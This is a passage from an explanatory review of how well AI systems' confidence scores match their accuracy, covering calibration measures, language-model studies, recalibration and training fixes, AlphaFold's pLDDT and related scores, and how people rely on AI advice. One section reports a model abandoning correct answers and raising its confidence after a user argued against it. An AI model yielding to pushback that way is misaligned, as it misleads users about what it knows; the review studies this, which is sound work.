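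The same ambiguity affects agents that work through long tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that the confidence an agent gives at each step should predict whether the whole task will succeed, because several actions may be acceptable at any one step. The chance that the whole task succeeds can be much lower than the chance that any one step is right, because small error rates add up over many steps, as they do over many citations.

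### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a system has made 200 suggestions, and the laboratory has tested them all.

| Stated confidence | Suggestions | Right | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the share of suggestions in each group:

calibration error = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175

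On average, the stated confidence differs from the actual accuracy by 17.5 percentage points. Real scores are usually spread over the whole scale, so researchers have to group them into bins, and the average gap they calculate depends on where they draw the boundaries.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average of

(stated confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the suggestion was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. The suggestions marked 90% score 0.60 × 0.1² + 0.40 × 0.9² = 0.33, and those marked 60% score 0.55 × 0.4² + 0.45 × 0.6² = 0.25. The average is 0.29. Overall, 57.5% of the suggestions were right, and a system that put 57.5% on every one of them would have scored 0.244. The laboratory would have had better probabilities by ignoring the scores and using the overall success rate.

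The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The score also depends on how hard the outcomes are to forecast. Someone who guesses blindly among four options and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875, which is better than 0.244 only because the outcome is easier to forecast. Brier scores are therefore comparable only on the same set of questions.

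### Calibration and separation

A system that gives every suggestion a score of 57.5% has a calibration error of zero if 57.5% of its suggestions are right, but its scores don't help the chemist choose what to test. She needs scores that are higher for right suggestions than for wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right suggestion has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

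In the example, the AUROC is 0.53, barely better than chance. If the laboratory relabels every 90% as 60% and every 60% as 55%, the calibration error falls to zero, but the AUROC stays at 0.53 because the order of the scores hasn't changed. The Brier score falls to just under 0.244, so the corrected scores are hardly more useful than the constant score.

The decision determines which property matters more. If the chemist must fill ten places in the queue, only the order counts. She needs the actual probability to decide whether a suggestion is worth testing at all. For example, when a success is worth twice the cost of a test, a suggestion is worth testing only if its chance of success is above 50%.

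### Results on questions with known answers

Developers rarely publish calibration results for new models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no such results in any of them. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included some.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, using an analysis they had registered in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic problems, but most were underconfident on easier sets, such as science trivia.

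To vary only the difficulty, the researchers gave the models a person's sex and current age and asked them to guess the age at which the person would die. The models also had to state the chance that their guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. US life tables gave the real chance. For a guess within one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the real figure was 9.6%. For a guess within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the real figure was 92.0%. Like people, the models raised their confidence as the task got easier, but not by enough.

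Reasoning models did much better at this task, with a correlation of 0.94 between their confidence and the real chance, compared with 0.48 for the other models. But anyone can tell from the question how hard it is, because one year is a narrower target than 20, and this is seldom possible with a question about an untested catalyst.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers report that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, which was Claude Opus 4.6. That is thin evidence, since both had a Brier score of 0.103. It is more telling that five of the 15 models scored worse than the 0.1875 of a blind guesser who always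 states 25%.

The best models had about the same Brier score as a human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and one minute per question. But the volunteer answered only 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for Gemini. If each had given their overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The volunteer's actual confidence scores cut that figure by about half, and Gemini's by a little over a quarter. The comparison includes only one person, but it suggests that Gemini's good Brier score came more from its accuracy than from identifying which answers were wrong.

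The same models look much worse on harder questions. Scale AI, a data company, publishes calibration errors for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, based on the models' stated confidence. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's February 2026 figures as 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 46% for Claude Opus 4.6. This version of the measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more. The entry also cites a FutureHouse investigation, which suggested that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A faulty answer key makes models look more overconfident than they are, because it marks some right answers wrong, but such errors are unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

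Conversation can make calibration worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked Llama 3.1 8B trivia questions and then sent a message arguing against its answer. The calibration error of its token probabilities rose from 6.4 to 26.4 percentage points, and that of its stated confidence from 22.0 to 41.7. The model changed many right answers to wrong ones, and it gave some of the wrong ones with higher confidence than before. In *Not One Belief* (2026), the stated confidence of another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed mainly with the number of turns and not with the evidence. A chemist who argues with a model about its suggestion should therefore not treat the score it gives afterwards as an update of the first one.

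### Results on scientific predictions

A model's stated confidence can be almost useless for judging whether it has correctly predicted the result of an experiment. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, descriptions of 405 recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry and asked them to predict the results. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20% of the time. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence they stated.

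The experts were much better at recognising which outcomes they could predict. They rated how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated lowest to about 80% on those they rated highest. Their ratings also predicted which questions the models would get right better than the models' own ratings did. A laboratory could therefore ask an experienced colleague whether a result is predictable before looking at the model's score.

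Models also give ranges that are too narrow. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), ranges meant to contain an experiment's outcome 80% of the time did so in 33 of 59 cases (56%). In *The Little Scientist* (2026), research agents predicted their own code's performance before running it. Between 32% and 61% of the results fell within the predicted range, depending on the set-up, and most of the others fell below it. The predictions didn't improve over the course of a run.

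Newer models have some ability to rank scientific claims, but the probabilities they state are still poor. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The models saw results from up to 16 related experiments and stated the probability that each hypothesis was true. They ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737 respectively. But their probabilities were too low on average, so their Brier scores were no better than those from always stating 50%.

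Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, but the score here is the probability that the hypothesis is true, not the probability that the model's verdict is right. If a model gives each hypothesis in a group a 10% probability and 30% of them are true, it is underconfident in the hypotheses and overconfident in rejecting them. The low probabilities may also have been reasonable, because the researchers chose the hypotheses so that exactly half were true, which is not the case in the original data. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but made their ranking worse.

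A striking gap between ranking and calibration appeared in a test on open mathematical problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated, and the model worked on the remaining 87 for about three weeks.

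| Stated chance of settling the conjecture | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

The model's average confidence was 61.7%, but it settled only 9 of the 87 conjectures (10.3%) with computer-checked proofs. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.093 that a constant estimate of 10.3% would have given. The confidence scores still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714, and the 17 conjectures with scores of 75% or more were over three times as likely to be settled as the others. A mathematician with time for 17 problems would have done well to choose those 17, but should not have expected 13 or more solutions, as the scores implied.

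Some of the overconfidence probably arises because a model that picks the problems it thinks it can solve will also pick many whose difficulty it has underestimated. The ranking result is less certain than the overconfidence, because it depends on nine successes, several of them on linked problems solved by the same argument. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible first step for most of a proof. For instance, the conjecture it gave 90% confidence reduced to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

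### The gap between internal and stated confidence

A model's activations often contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, compared several signals from the small model Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model's stated confidence was near the maximum 97.7% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.554. A measure of how spread out its token probabilities were reached 0.701, and probes on its activations reached between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on where they read.

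Miao and Ungar (2026) offer an explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then trained one probe to predict this share from the activations and another to predict the confidence the model would state. Each probe defines the direction in which the activations must change for its prediction to rise. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if at right angles and −1 if opposite.

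For Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence was below 0.04 in every layer. Changing the activations in the direction of higher accuracy would thus barely change the predicted stated confidence. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so the two signals look unrelated. The researchers got a similar result when they compared sets of ten directions instead of single ones.

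Miao and Ungar then asked the model for its confidence and the solution together. They used a different calculation of similarity, based on the average difference between high and low cases. The similarity peaked at +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They call this reasoning contamination and suggest that the model treats signs of effort as signs of success.

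The experiment doesn't fully support the name. In the joint prompt, the researchers asked the model for the rating and then the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written either. No reasoning had taken place by then, so the reversal must come from the instruction to do both tasks. It is also unknown whether larger models behave the same way.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, which answered questions and then rated its answers. The researchers took the activations from just after a low-confidence answer and inserted them at the same point after a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The model had therefore computed something like a confidence level as soon as it finished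 the answer, before stating one. These activations also explained differences in stated confidence that the token probabilities did not.

The two studies are compatible. Kumaran and colleagues show that stated confidence draws on an evaluation of the answer, and Miao and Ungar show that the stated confidence of smaller models omits much of the information in their activations. The order of the tasks may also matter, since only Gemma had an answer to evaluate. Until someone compares the two orders directly, asking for the score after the answer seems safer.

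### Correcting the numbers afterwards

The simplest repair is temperature scaling. It needs a record of past scores and outcomes, but no access to the model's internals. It converts each score *p* into log-odds and divides by a single number, *T*:

log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *T*

Here *q* is the corrected score. In the example with 200 suggestions, a *T* of about 5.4 correctly lowers 90% to 60%, but it also lowers 60% to 52%, when the true figure was 55%. A related method, Platt scaling, adds a second parameter and could fit both groups exactly.

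Temperature scaling and Platt scaling don't improve how well scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones, as long as higher scores stay higher. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), temperature scaling cut the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions from 0.386 to 0.154, but the AUROC, which measures this separation, stayed at 0.794. Igoe and colleagues found that Platt scaling fixed most of the calibration problem on their biological hypotheses without changing the ranking.

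Conformal prediction produces a range instead of a corrected score. Suppose a laboratory has predicted and measured conductivities for 99 films that were not used to train the model. To get an 80% range, the software sorts the 99 errors by size and takes the 80th smallest. If that error is 6 units, the range for the next film is the prediction plus or minus 6. If the next film is like a random draw from the same source as the 99, the range will contain the true value at least 80% of the time, however bad the model is, though a bad model will produce a wide range. The guarantee is an average over films, so the range may be too narrow for one kind of film and too wide for another.

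### Changing the model

Developers can also train a model to state better probabilities. This requires access to the weights and thousands of questions with known answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe a common reward:

reward = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

Here *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score, so for any given answer, the model's average reward is highest when it states the true chance of being right.

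In practice, the model learns only from the scores it tries during training. Three models that Wang and colleagues examined gave confidence scores below 50% in fewer than one in twenty responses, even when they were wrong. Training one of them, Qwen3-8B, with this reward reduced its calibration error but didn't raise its AUROC. The model had shifted its usual scores to match its average accuracy without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

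To fix this, they first trained the model on examples that cover the whole confidence scale. Each response gets a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the result of that response, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. After this first round, training with the same rewards improved both calibration and separation.

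Cacioli's experiment failed for a similar reason. Following the registered plan, Cacioli trained the model only on questions it usually got right, so nearly all the targets were high, and the AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. In a second, unregistered attempt, Cacioli included the questions the model got wrong, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. The model now gave a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%, a calibration error of about 0.176. The error was almost the same in the example with 200 suggestions, where the scores were nearly useless for choosing between them. Accuracy on the trivia questions dropped by 7.5 percentage points.

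Training worked better on the biological hypotheses. Igoe and colleagues trained a model much smaller than Claude Opus 5 on 32,000 cases from each of three fields, and its best version reached an AUROC of 0.820 and a Brier score of 0.177. They also used a version of it to choose which experiment to do next, and its choices yielded about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as those of the best leading model.

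Miao and Ungar propose correcting a model's stated confidence by steering, which changes the model's activations but not its weights. A probe estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly, and a pattern added to the activations then raises or lowers the stated confidence to match that estimate. On mathematics problems, this cut the calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral 7B, and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. The method needs access to the activations, questions with known answers to train the probe, and a separate run for the confidence rating. A laboratory with all of these could skip the steering and use the probe's estimate directly, since steering only tries to make the stated confidence match it.

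### Why calibration can fail on new problems

All these repairs rely on cases with known outcomes. Suppose a chemist checks 100 past suggestions marked 80% and finds that 80 worked, so the score is perfectly calibrated on that record. Those 80 were 76 of the 90 suggestions about familiar polymers and only 4 of the 10 about an unfamiliar family. If her next project deals only with the unfamiliar family, about 40% of the suggestions marked 80% will work. A conformal range would fail in the same way, because the new films do not come from the same source as the old ones.

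Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on factual questions. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked how often the models were right. In other subjects, they tracked how consistently the models gave the same answer. Consistency is a reasonable guide to accuracy when a model's mistakes vary between attempts, but it fails when the model has learned something false and repeats it every time. Research questions are likely to include such cases, because widely held beliefs that turn out to be wrong will appear often in the training data.

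It is hard to predict whether a score will keep its scale or its ability to rank hypotheses when it is applied to new problems. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two biological fields and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed on roughly the right scale, but it became much worse at ranking the hypotheses. The scale may have held only because half of the hypotheses in every field were true, which no laboratory can count on. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra ranked the conjectures usefully, but its probabilities were far too high.

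The chemist therefore has to check both against the first results from the new family, using scores she wrote down before each experiment. This takes many experiments, because even if 24 of the first 30 suggestions scored at 80% succeed, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

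## AlphaFold's confidence score as a worked case

Biologists routinely use AlphaFold's confidence score, which researchers have tested far more thoroughly than any chatbot's. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids, called residues once they are part of a chain. The *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, from Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, offers more than 260 million predictions. Every residue in them has a confidence score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT, the predicted local distance difference test.

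### What pLDDT measures

The local distance difference test, or lDDT, is an older measure that compares a predicted structure with an experimental one. For each residue, it takes the distances to nearby residues in the experimental structure, usually those within 15 ångströms (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). It then checks how many of these distances the prediction reproduces:

lDDT = 100 × (*s*(0.5) + *s*(1) + *s*(2) + *s*(4)) / 4

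Here *s*(1) is the share of distances that are right to within 1 Å, and so on. If a prediction gets 60% of a residue's distances right to within 0.5 Å, 80% to within 1 Å, 95% to within 2 Å and all of them to within 4 Å, the residue's lDDT is about 84.

Most proteins have no experimental structure to compare with a prediction, so AlphaFold estimates the lDDT. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* (Cazals and Sarti, 2026) explains that one part of the network receives 384 numbers per residue from the rest of the network. This part is trained on proteins with known structures to predict the lDDT from those numbers. Its prediction for a new protein is the pLDDT.

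A pLDDT of 84 is a predicted quality score, not an 84% chance that the residue is in the right place. The lDDT has no single cut-off between right and wrong, so it does not define an outcome that could have an 84% probability.

The database colours each structure by its scores.

| pLDDT | Confidence | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 90 and above | Very high | Dark blue |
| 70 to 90 | High | Light blue |
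| 50 to 70 | Low | Yellow |
| Below 50 | Very low | Orange |

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that the backbone of the chain is generally correct at scores above the 70 cut-off. Above the 90 cut-off, about 80% of the side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids, also point the right way.

Because pLDDT is local, it doesn't show whether AlphaFold has arranged the parts of a protein correctly. Many proteins consist of several compact domains joined by flexible links, and each domain may be dark blue even when its position relative to the others is close to arbitrary. AlphaFold has a separate output for this, the predicted aligned error. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* (Varadi, Anyango and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the expected error in the position of residue *x* if the predicted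 and true structures are aligned on residue *y*. It is measured in ångströms, up to a maximum of 31.75, and lower values are better. For one protein in the database, the error is low between residues 1–500 and residues 1200–1700 but high between either region and the stretch that separates them, so a biologist can't infer anything from where the picture places that stretch relative to them.

### Good calibration and large errors

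Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues compared pLDDT with the actual lDDT for almost 2.8 million residues in 10,215 protein chains that were not in the training data. The best-fitting line was

actual lDDT = 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9

Residues with a pLDDT of 90 had an actual lDDT of about 89 on average, and those with a pLDDT of 50 averaged about 50. The score is very well calibrated, since it closely matches the average quality. Its correlation with actual lDDT was 0.73, so it accounts for about half of the variation between residues, and an individual residue's actual lDDT can be far from its score.

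Two years later, the score looked worse in a comparison with crystal structures. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) superimposed each predicted chain on the experimental structure and measured how far each residue's central carbon atom was from its experimental position. As a baseline, they made the same measurement between pairs of experimental structures of one protein in different crystal forms.

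| | Median error | Residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| pLDDT 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The figures for the lower bands are less certain, because 86% of the residues scored above 90 and only about 4% scored below 80. In the top row, residues scoring above 90 were twice as likely to be off by more than 2 Å as residues in a second crystal form. This result, though from one sample, contradicts a common reading of the score. *Computational modelling of the equine arteritis virus GP5/M Dimer*, a virology paper, describes a score above 90 as "equivalent to structures determined by experiments". It also colours high scores red and low ones blue, so a reader used to the AlphaFold database, where blue marks high scores, could mistake the least reliable regions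 for the most reliable.

The table is compatible with the good calibration reported in 2021 because the two measure different things. Suppose a prediction is correct except for a 5-degree bend in the middle of a long protein. Nearly all the distances between neighbouring atoms stay the same, so the lDDT stays close to 100. But if a biologist superimposes the prediction on the true structure at one end, a residue 40 Å beyond the bend will be about 3.5 Å out of place.

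Terwilliger and colleagues found this kind of distortion. For residues with a pLDDT above 70, distances between atoms 4 to 8 Å apart were typically off by 0.1 Å, no more than the difference between two crystal forms of the same protein. For atoms about 50 Å apart, the difference was 0.7 Å, compared with 0.4 Å between crystal forms. After software smoothed out the distortion, the median deviation per structure fell from 1.0 to 0.4 Å, the same as for crystal forms given the same treatment. The researchers concluded that their results agreed with DeepMind's own calibration.

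Terwilliger and colleagues checked the predicted side chains after placing them on the experimental backbone, so distortion doesn't explain the errors they found. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains differed substantially from the experimental structure, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the X-ray data. When experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms were compared, the figures were 6% and 2%. AlphaFold 2's pLDDT is an estimate of lDDT calculated only from the central carbon atom of each residue, so it measures side chains indirectly at best.

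Side chains are important to a chemist who wants to fit a drug into a pocket. Terwilliger and colleagues estimate that between 7% and 20% of side chains are wrong. If ten side chains line the pocket and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is between 0.8¹⁰ and 0.93¹⁰, or 11% to 48%, even if the whole pocket is blue. The residues that biologists had singled out in their papers on these proteins were no more reliable, since 7% of those were also incompatible with the data.

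### Low scores, disorder and implausible helices

Parts of many proteins have no fixed shape, a property biologists call intrinsic disorder. AlphaFold usually draws these parts as long, loose ribbons with pLDDT scores below 50. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found that pLDDT, with an AUROC of 0.897, detected disorder about as well as the best specialised software of the time. Many of the low scores in human proteins are therefore probably correct signs that there is no fixed structure to predict.

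A low score can also mean that a structure exists and AlphaFold has missed it. Some regions fold only when attached to another protein, and AlphaFold 2 normally receives one chain at a time. In one example from Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, the part of a chain that wraps around its partners had low scores and mostly the wrong shape. A low score doesn't show whether a region is like this one or permanently disordered. The score also doesn't measure how much a folded protein moves. Cazals and Sarti cite an analysis that found no relation between pLDDT and flexibility in compact proteins.

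High scores can also mislead in disordered regions. Sarti and Cazals (2026), in *Fold or flop*, describe two implausible shapes that recur in AlphaFold's predictions, often with scores above 70. One is a single helix of 100 to 300 residues, often sharply bent. The other is a beta solenoid, in which the chain winds into a coil of flat strands. They also looked at 273 proteins with laboratory evidence of disorder but no experimental structure. In some groups of these proteins, AlphaFold predicted a regular structure, mostly long helices, for up to 80% of the disordered residues.

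The 2021 calibration test could hardly have detected this problem, because it used residues that experimenters had located, and a disordered region usually has no fixed positions to compare with. A local measure is also poorly suited to detecting an odd overall shape, since a helix looks normal up close. Some of these helices may be real shapes that the region takes when it binds to a partner, but scientists can't tell that from the score.

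Sarti and Cazals propose a second score, abstraqt, to use alongside pLDDT. For each residue, they count how many residues lie within 10 Å of it and of each of its neighbours, then find the 100 most similar patterns of counts among 100,000 residues they had labelled plausible or implausible. The score is the share of those 100 labelled plausible. In 3,711 of 23,393 predictions for human proteins (16%), at least a tenth of the residues had a pLDDT of 70 or more but an abstraqt score of 0.3 or less. In 480 predictions (2%), at least half of the residues did.

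These percentages are not error rates. Sarti and Cazals did not calculate abstraqt's accuracy because they considered their labels too imprecise. Many of the "implausible" examples came from a rule for finding sharply bent helices and twisted strands in the same set of human proteins, so abstraqt unsurprisingly flagged mostly bent helices. Researchers can reasonably use abstraqt to choose which blue regions to inspect by eye.

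### AlphaFold 3 and later models

AlphaFold 2 does not model drugs, metal ions or chemical modifications, so a high score is not evidence that a pocket keeps its shape when something binds there. AlphaFold 3 can include these molecules. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a pLDDT for each atom, the predicted aligned error, and a new estimate of the error in each distance. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* explains that the AlphaFold 3 server colours each atom of a drug by its own score.

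Abramson and colleagues report that these scores track accuracy well, but AlphaFold 3 still predicts static structures. For example, it predicts the closed form of cereblon, a protein that several drugs target, whether or not a drug is bound, although the unbound protein is open. It can also predict compact structure in regions that are disordered. These regions usually get very low scores, but they may lack the ribbon-like look that helped users of AlphaFold 2 recognise them, so users have to rely more on the colours that show confidence.

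Newer systems often combine several scores into one. *CONFIDE* (2025) gives the formula for Boltz-1, an open model similar to AlphaFold 3:

confidence = 0.8 × pLDDT + 0.2 × pTM

Both pLDDT and pTM run from 0 to 1 here, and pTM estimates how well the predicted overall shape matches the real one. A protein with well-predicted domains in a doubtful arrangement might have a pLDDT of 0.95 and a pTM of 0.5, which still gives a high combined score of 0.86. For a drug bound to a protein, *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) distinguishes this kind of overall score from ipTM, which concerns the contact between the two. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced a system that more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test with drug-like molecules, but higher accuracy doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence scores.

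The confidence score can also mislead when a protein has been mutated. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, changed up to 70% of the residues in 200 proteins, choosing substitutions that should destroy the structure. With 40% of residues changed, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins on average. With 20% changed, its average confidence was 0.62, above the 0.6 that users commonly treat as high. Nobody determined the real structures of the mutants, but it is unlikely that most of them would fold as predicted. AlphaFold was trained almost entirely on stable natural proteins, so it has little basis for estimating whether a damaged sequence folds at all.

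Feldman and colleagues also call the confidence scores unreliable because AlphaFold 3 picked the best of its five candidate structures only about 25% of the time, when chance would give 20%. This matters little in most cases because the candidates were usually almost equally good. A wrong pick lowered the score by only 0.01 on average on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, although the largest loss was 0.17. Across different proteins, confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.59 for single chains and 0.72 for complexes. Confidence was also higher for proteins that resembled a structure available before the training cut-off (a correlation of 0.39). Feldman and colleagues take this as a sign that the score partly measures familiarity, but a well-calibrated score should also be higher for familiar shapes if AlphaFold is more accurate on them.

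A structure's confidence score is also a poor guide to how strongly two molecules bind. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Computational Models for Antibody–Antigen Binding Affinity* (2025) compared two interface scores with measured binding strength. The average correlations were −0.02 and −0.06 for AlphaFold 3, and 0.13 and 0.11 for Boltz-2. A predicted structure can correctly show where an antibody attaches to its target without showing how tightly it binds.

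Even for the position of the contact, a score can rank predictions very well and still be badly wrong as a probability. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson, 2026) tested ipTM on 62,681 AlphaFold 3 predictions of antibodies attached to their targets, treating the score as if it were the probability of meeting each of three standards of success.

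| Standard for the predicted contact | AUROC | Calibration error | Error after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.93 | 15 points | 3 points |
| Medium | 0.94 | 19 points | 1 point |
| High | 0.93 | 33 points | 1 point |

The errors differ because a prediction has only one ipTM, which cannot equal both its chance of being acceptable and its lower chance of being excellent. Sagadinov and colleagues therefore fitted a separate curve for each standard to convert the score into a success rate.

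The curves did not work reliably on other proteins. Applying curves from a general set of protein complexes to 304 complexes from the AlphaFold database lowered the calibration error for the high standard from 31 to 8 points, but raised it for the medium standard from 9 to 16. Curves fitted to about 30 of the database's own complexes had a lower calibration error than the raw score at all three standards. A laboratory can fit its own curves if it has a few dozen relevant complexes with known structures, but it must first decide how accurate a prediction has to be for its purpose.

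## How people read explanations and confidence scores

A rationale or a confidence score helps a scientist only if it leads to better decisions, which means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. They have measured it mostly with members of the public, who judged reviews, solved puzzles or answered exam questions. In most of these experiments, explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice but did not help them spot its mistakes.

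### Measuring reliance

Suppose a chemist predicts whether each of 100 new polymer films will conduct better than the current best one, then sees an AI system's predictions and may change her own. The simplest measure of her reliance is how often her final answer matches the AI's correct predictions and differs from its wrong ones. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this measure can't distinguish someone the AI persuaded from someone who already had the same answer. They therefore ask people for an answer before and after showing them the advice, and count only the cases where the first answer differs from the advice.

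| First answer | AI's advice | Films | After seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | She keeps her answer in all 55 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | She switches in 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | She keeps her answer in 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | She keeps her answer in all 15 |

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions of the two scores:

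acceptance of right advice = wrong first answers corrected / wrong first answers that met right advice = 15/20 = 75%

rejection of wrong advice = right first answers kept / right first answers that met wrong advice = 4/10 = 40%

The simple measure would have given 93% (70 of 75) and 16% (4 of 25). It overstates how gullible the chemist is, because it counts 15 mistakes she had already made on her own as caused by the AI.

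The advice has raised her accuracy from 65% to 74%. Now suppose the developers add explanations, and she corrects 18 of the 20 wrong answers but keeps only 2 of the 10 right ones. Her accuracy rises to 75%, although she has become worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Researchers who measured only accuracy would count this as a small success. The two kinds of error also have different consequences in a laboratory, where accepting a wrong suggestion wastes an experiment and rejecting a right one may mean missing a discovery.

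### Explanations and acceptance

Many early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions, but usually in tasks where the AI was much better than the people. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, still below the AI's 87% on its own. In such a task, anything that makes people accept more of the AI's advice will improve their decisions.

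*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used questions on which the AI and the average person were about equally accurate. The study recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Accuracy was about the same, at 88%, when the words behind the AI's answer were also highlighted.

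Explanations did not significantly improve on a plain confidence score in any of the three tasks, which used beer reviews, book reviews and LSAT questions. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes themselves.

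Schemmer and colleagues tested explanations on 200 people with their two-answer method. The explanations helped people accept right advice but not reject wrong advice, according to a summary in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). Schemmer and colleagues list other experiments from that period in which highlighting the important features of a case helped, hurt or made no difference.

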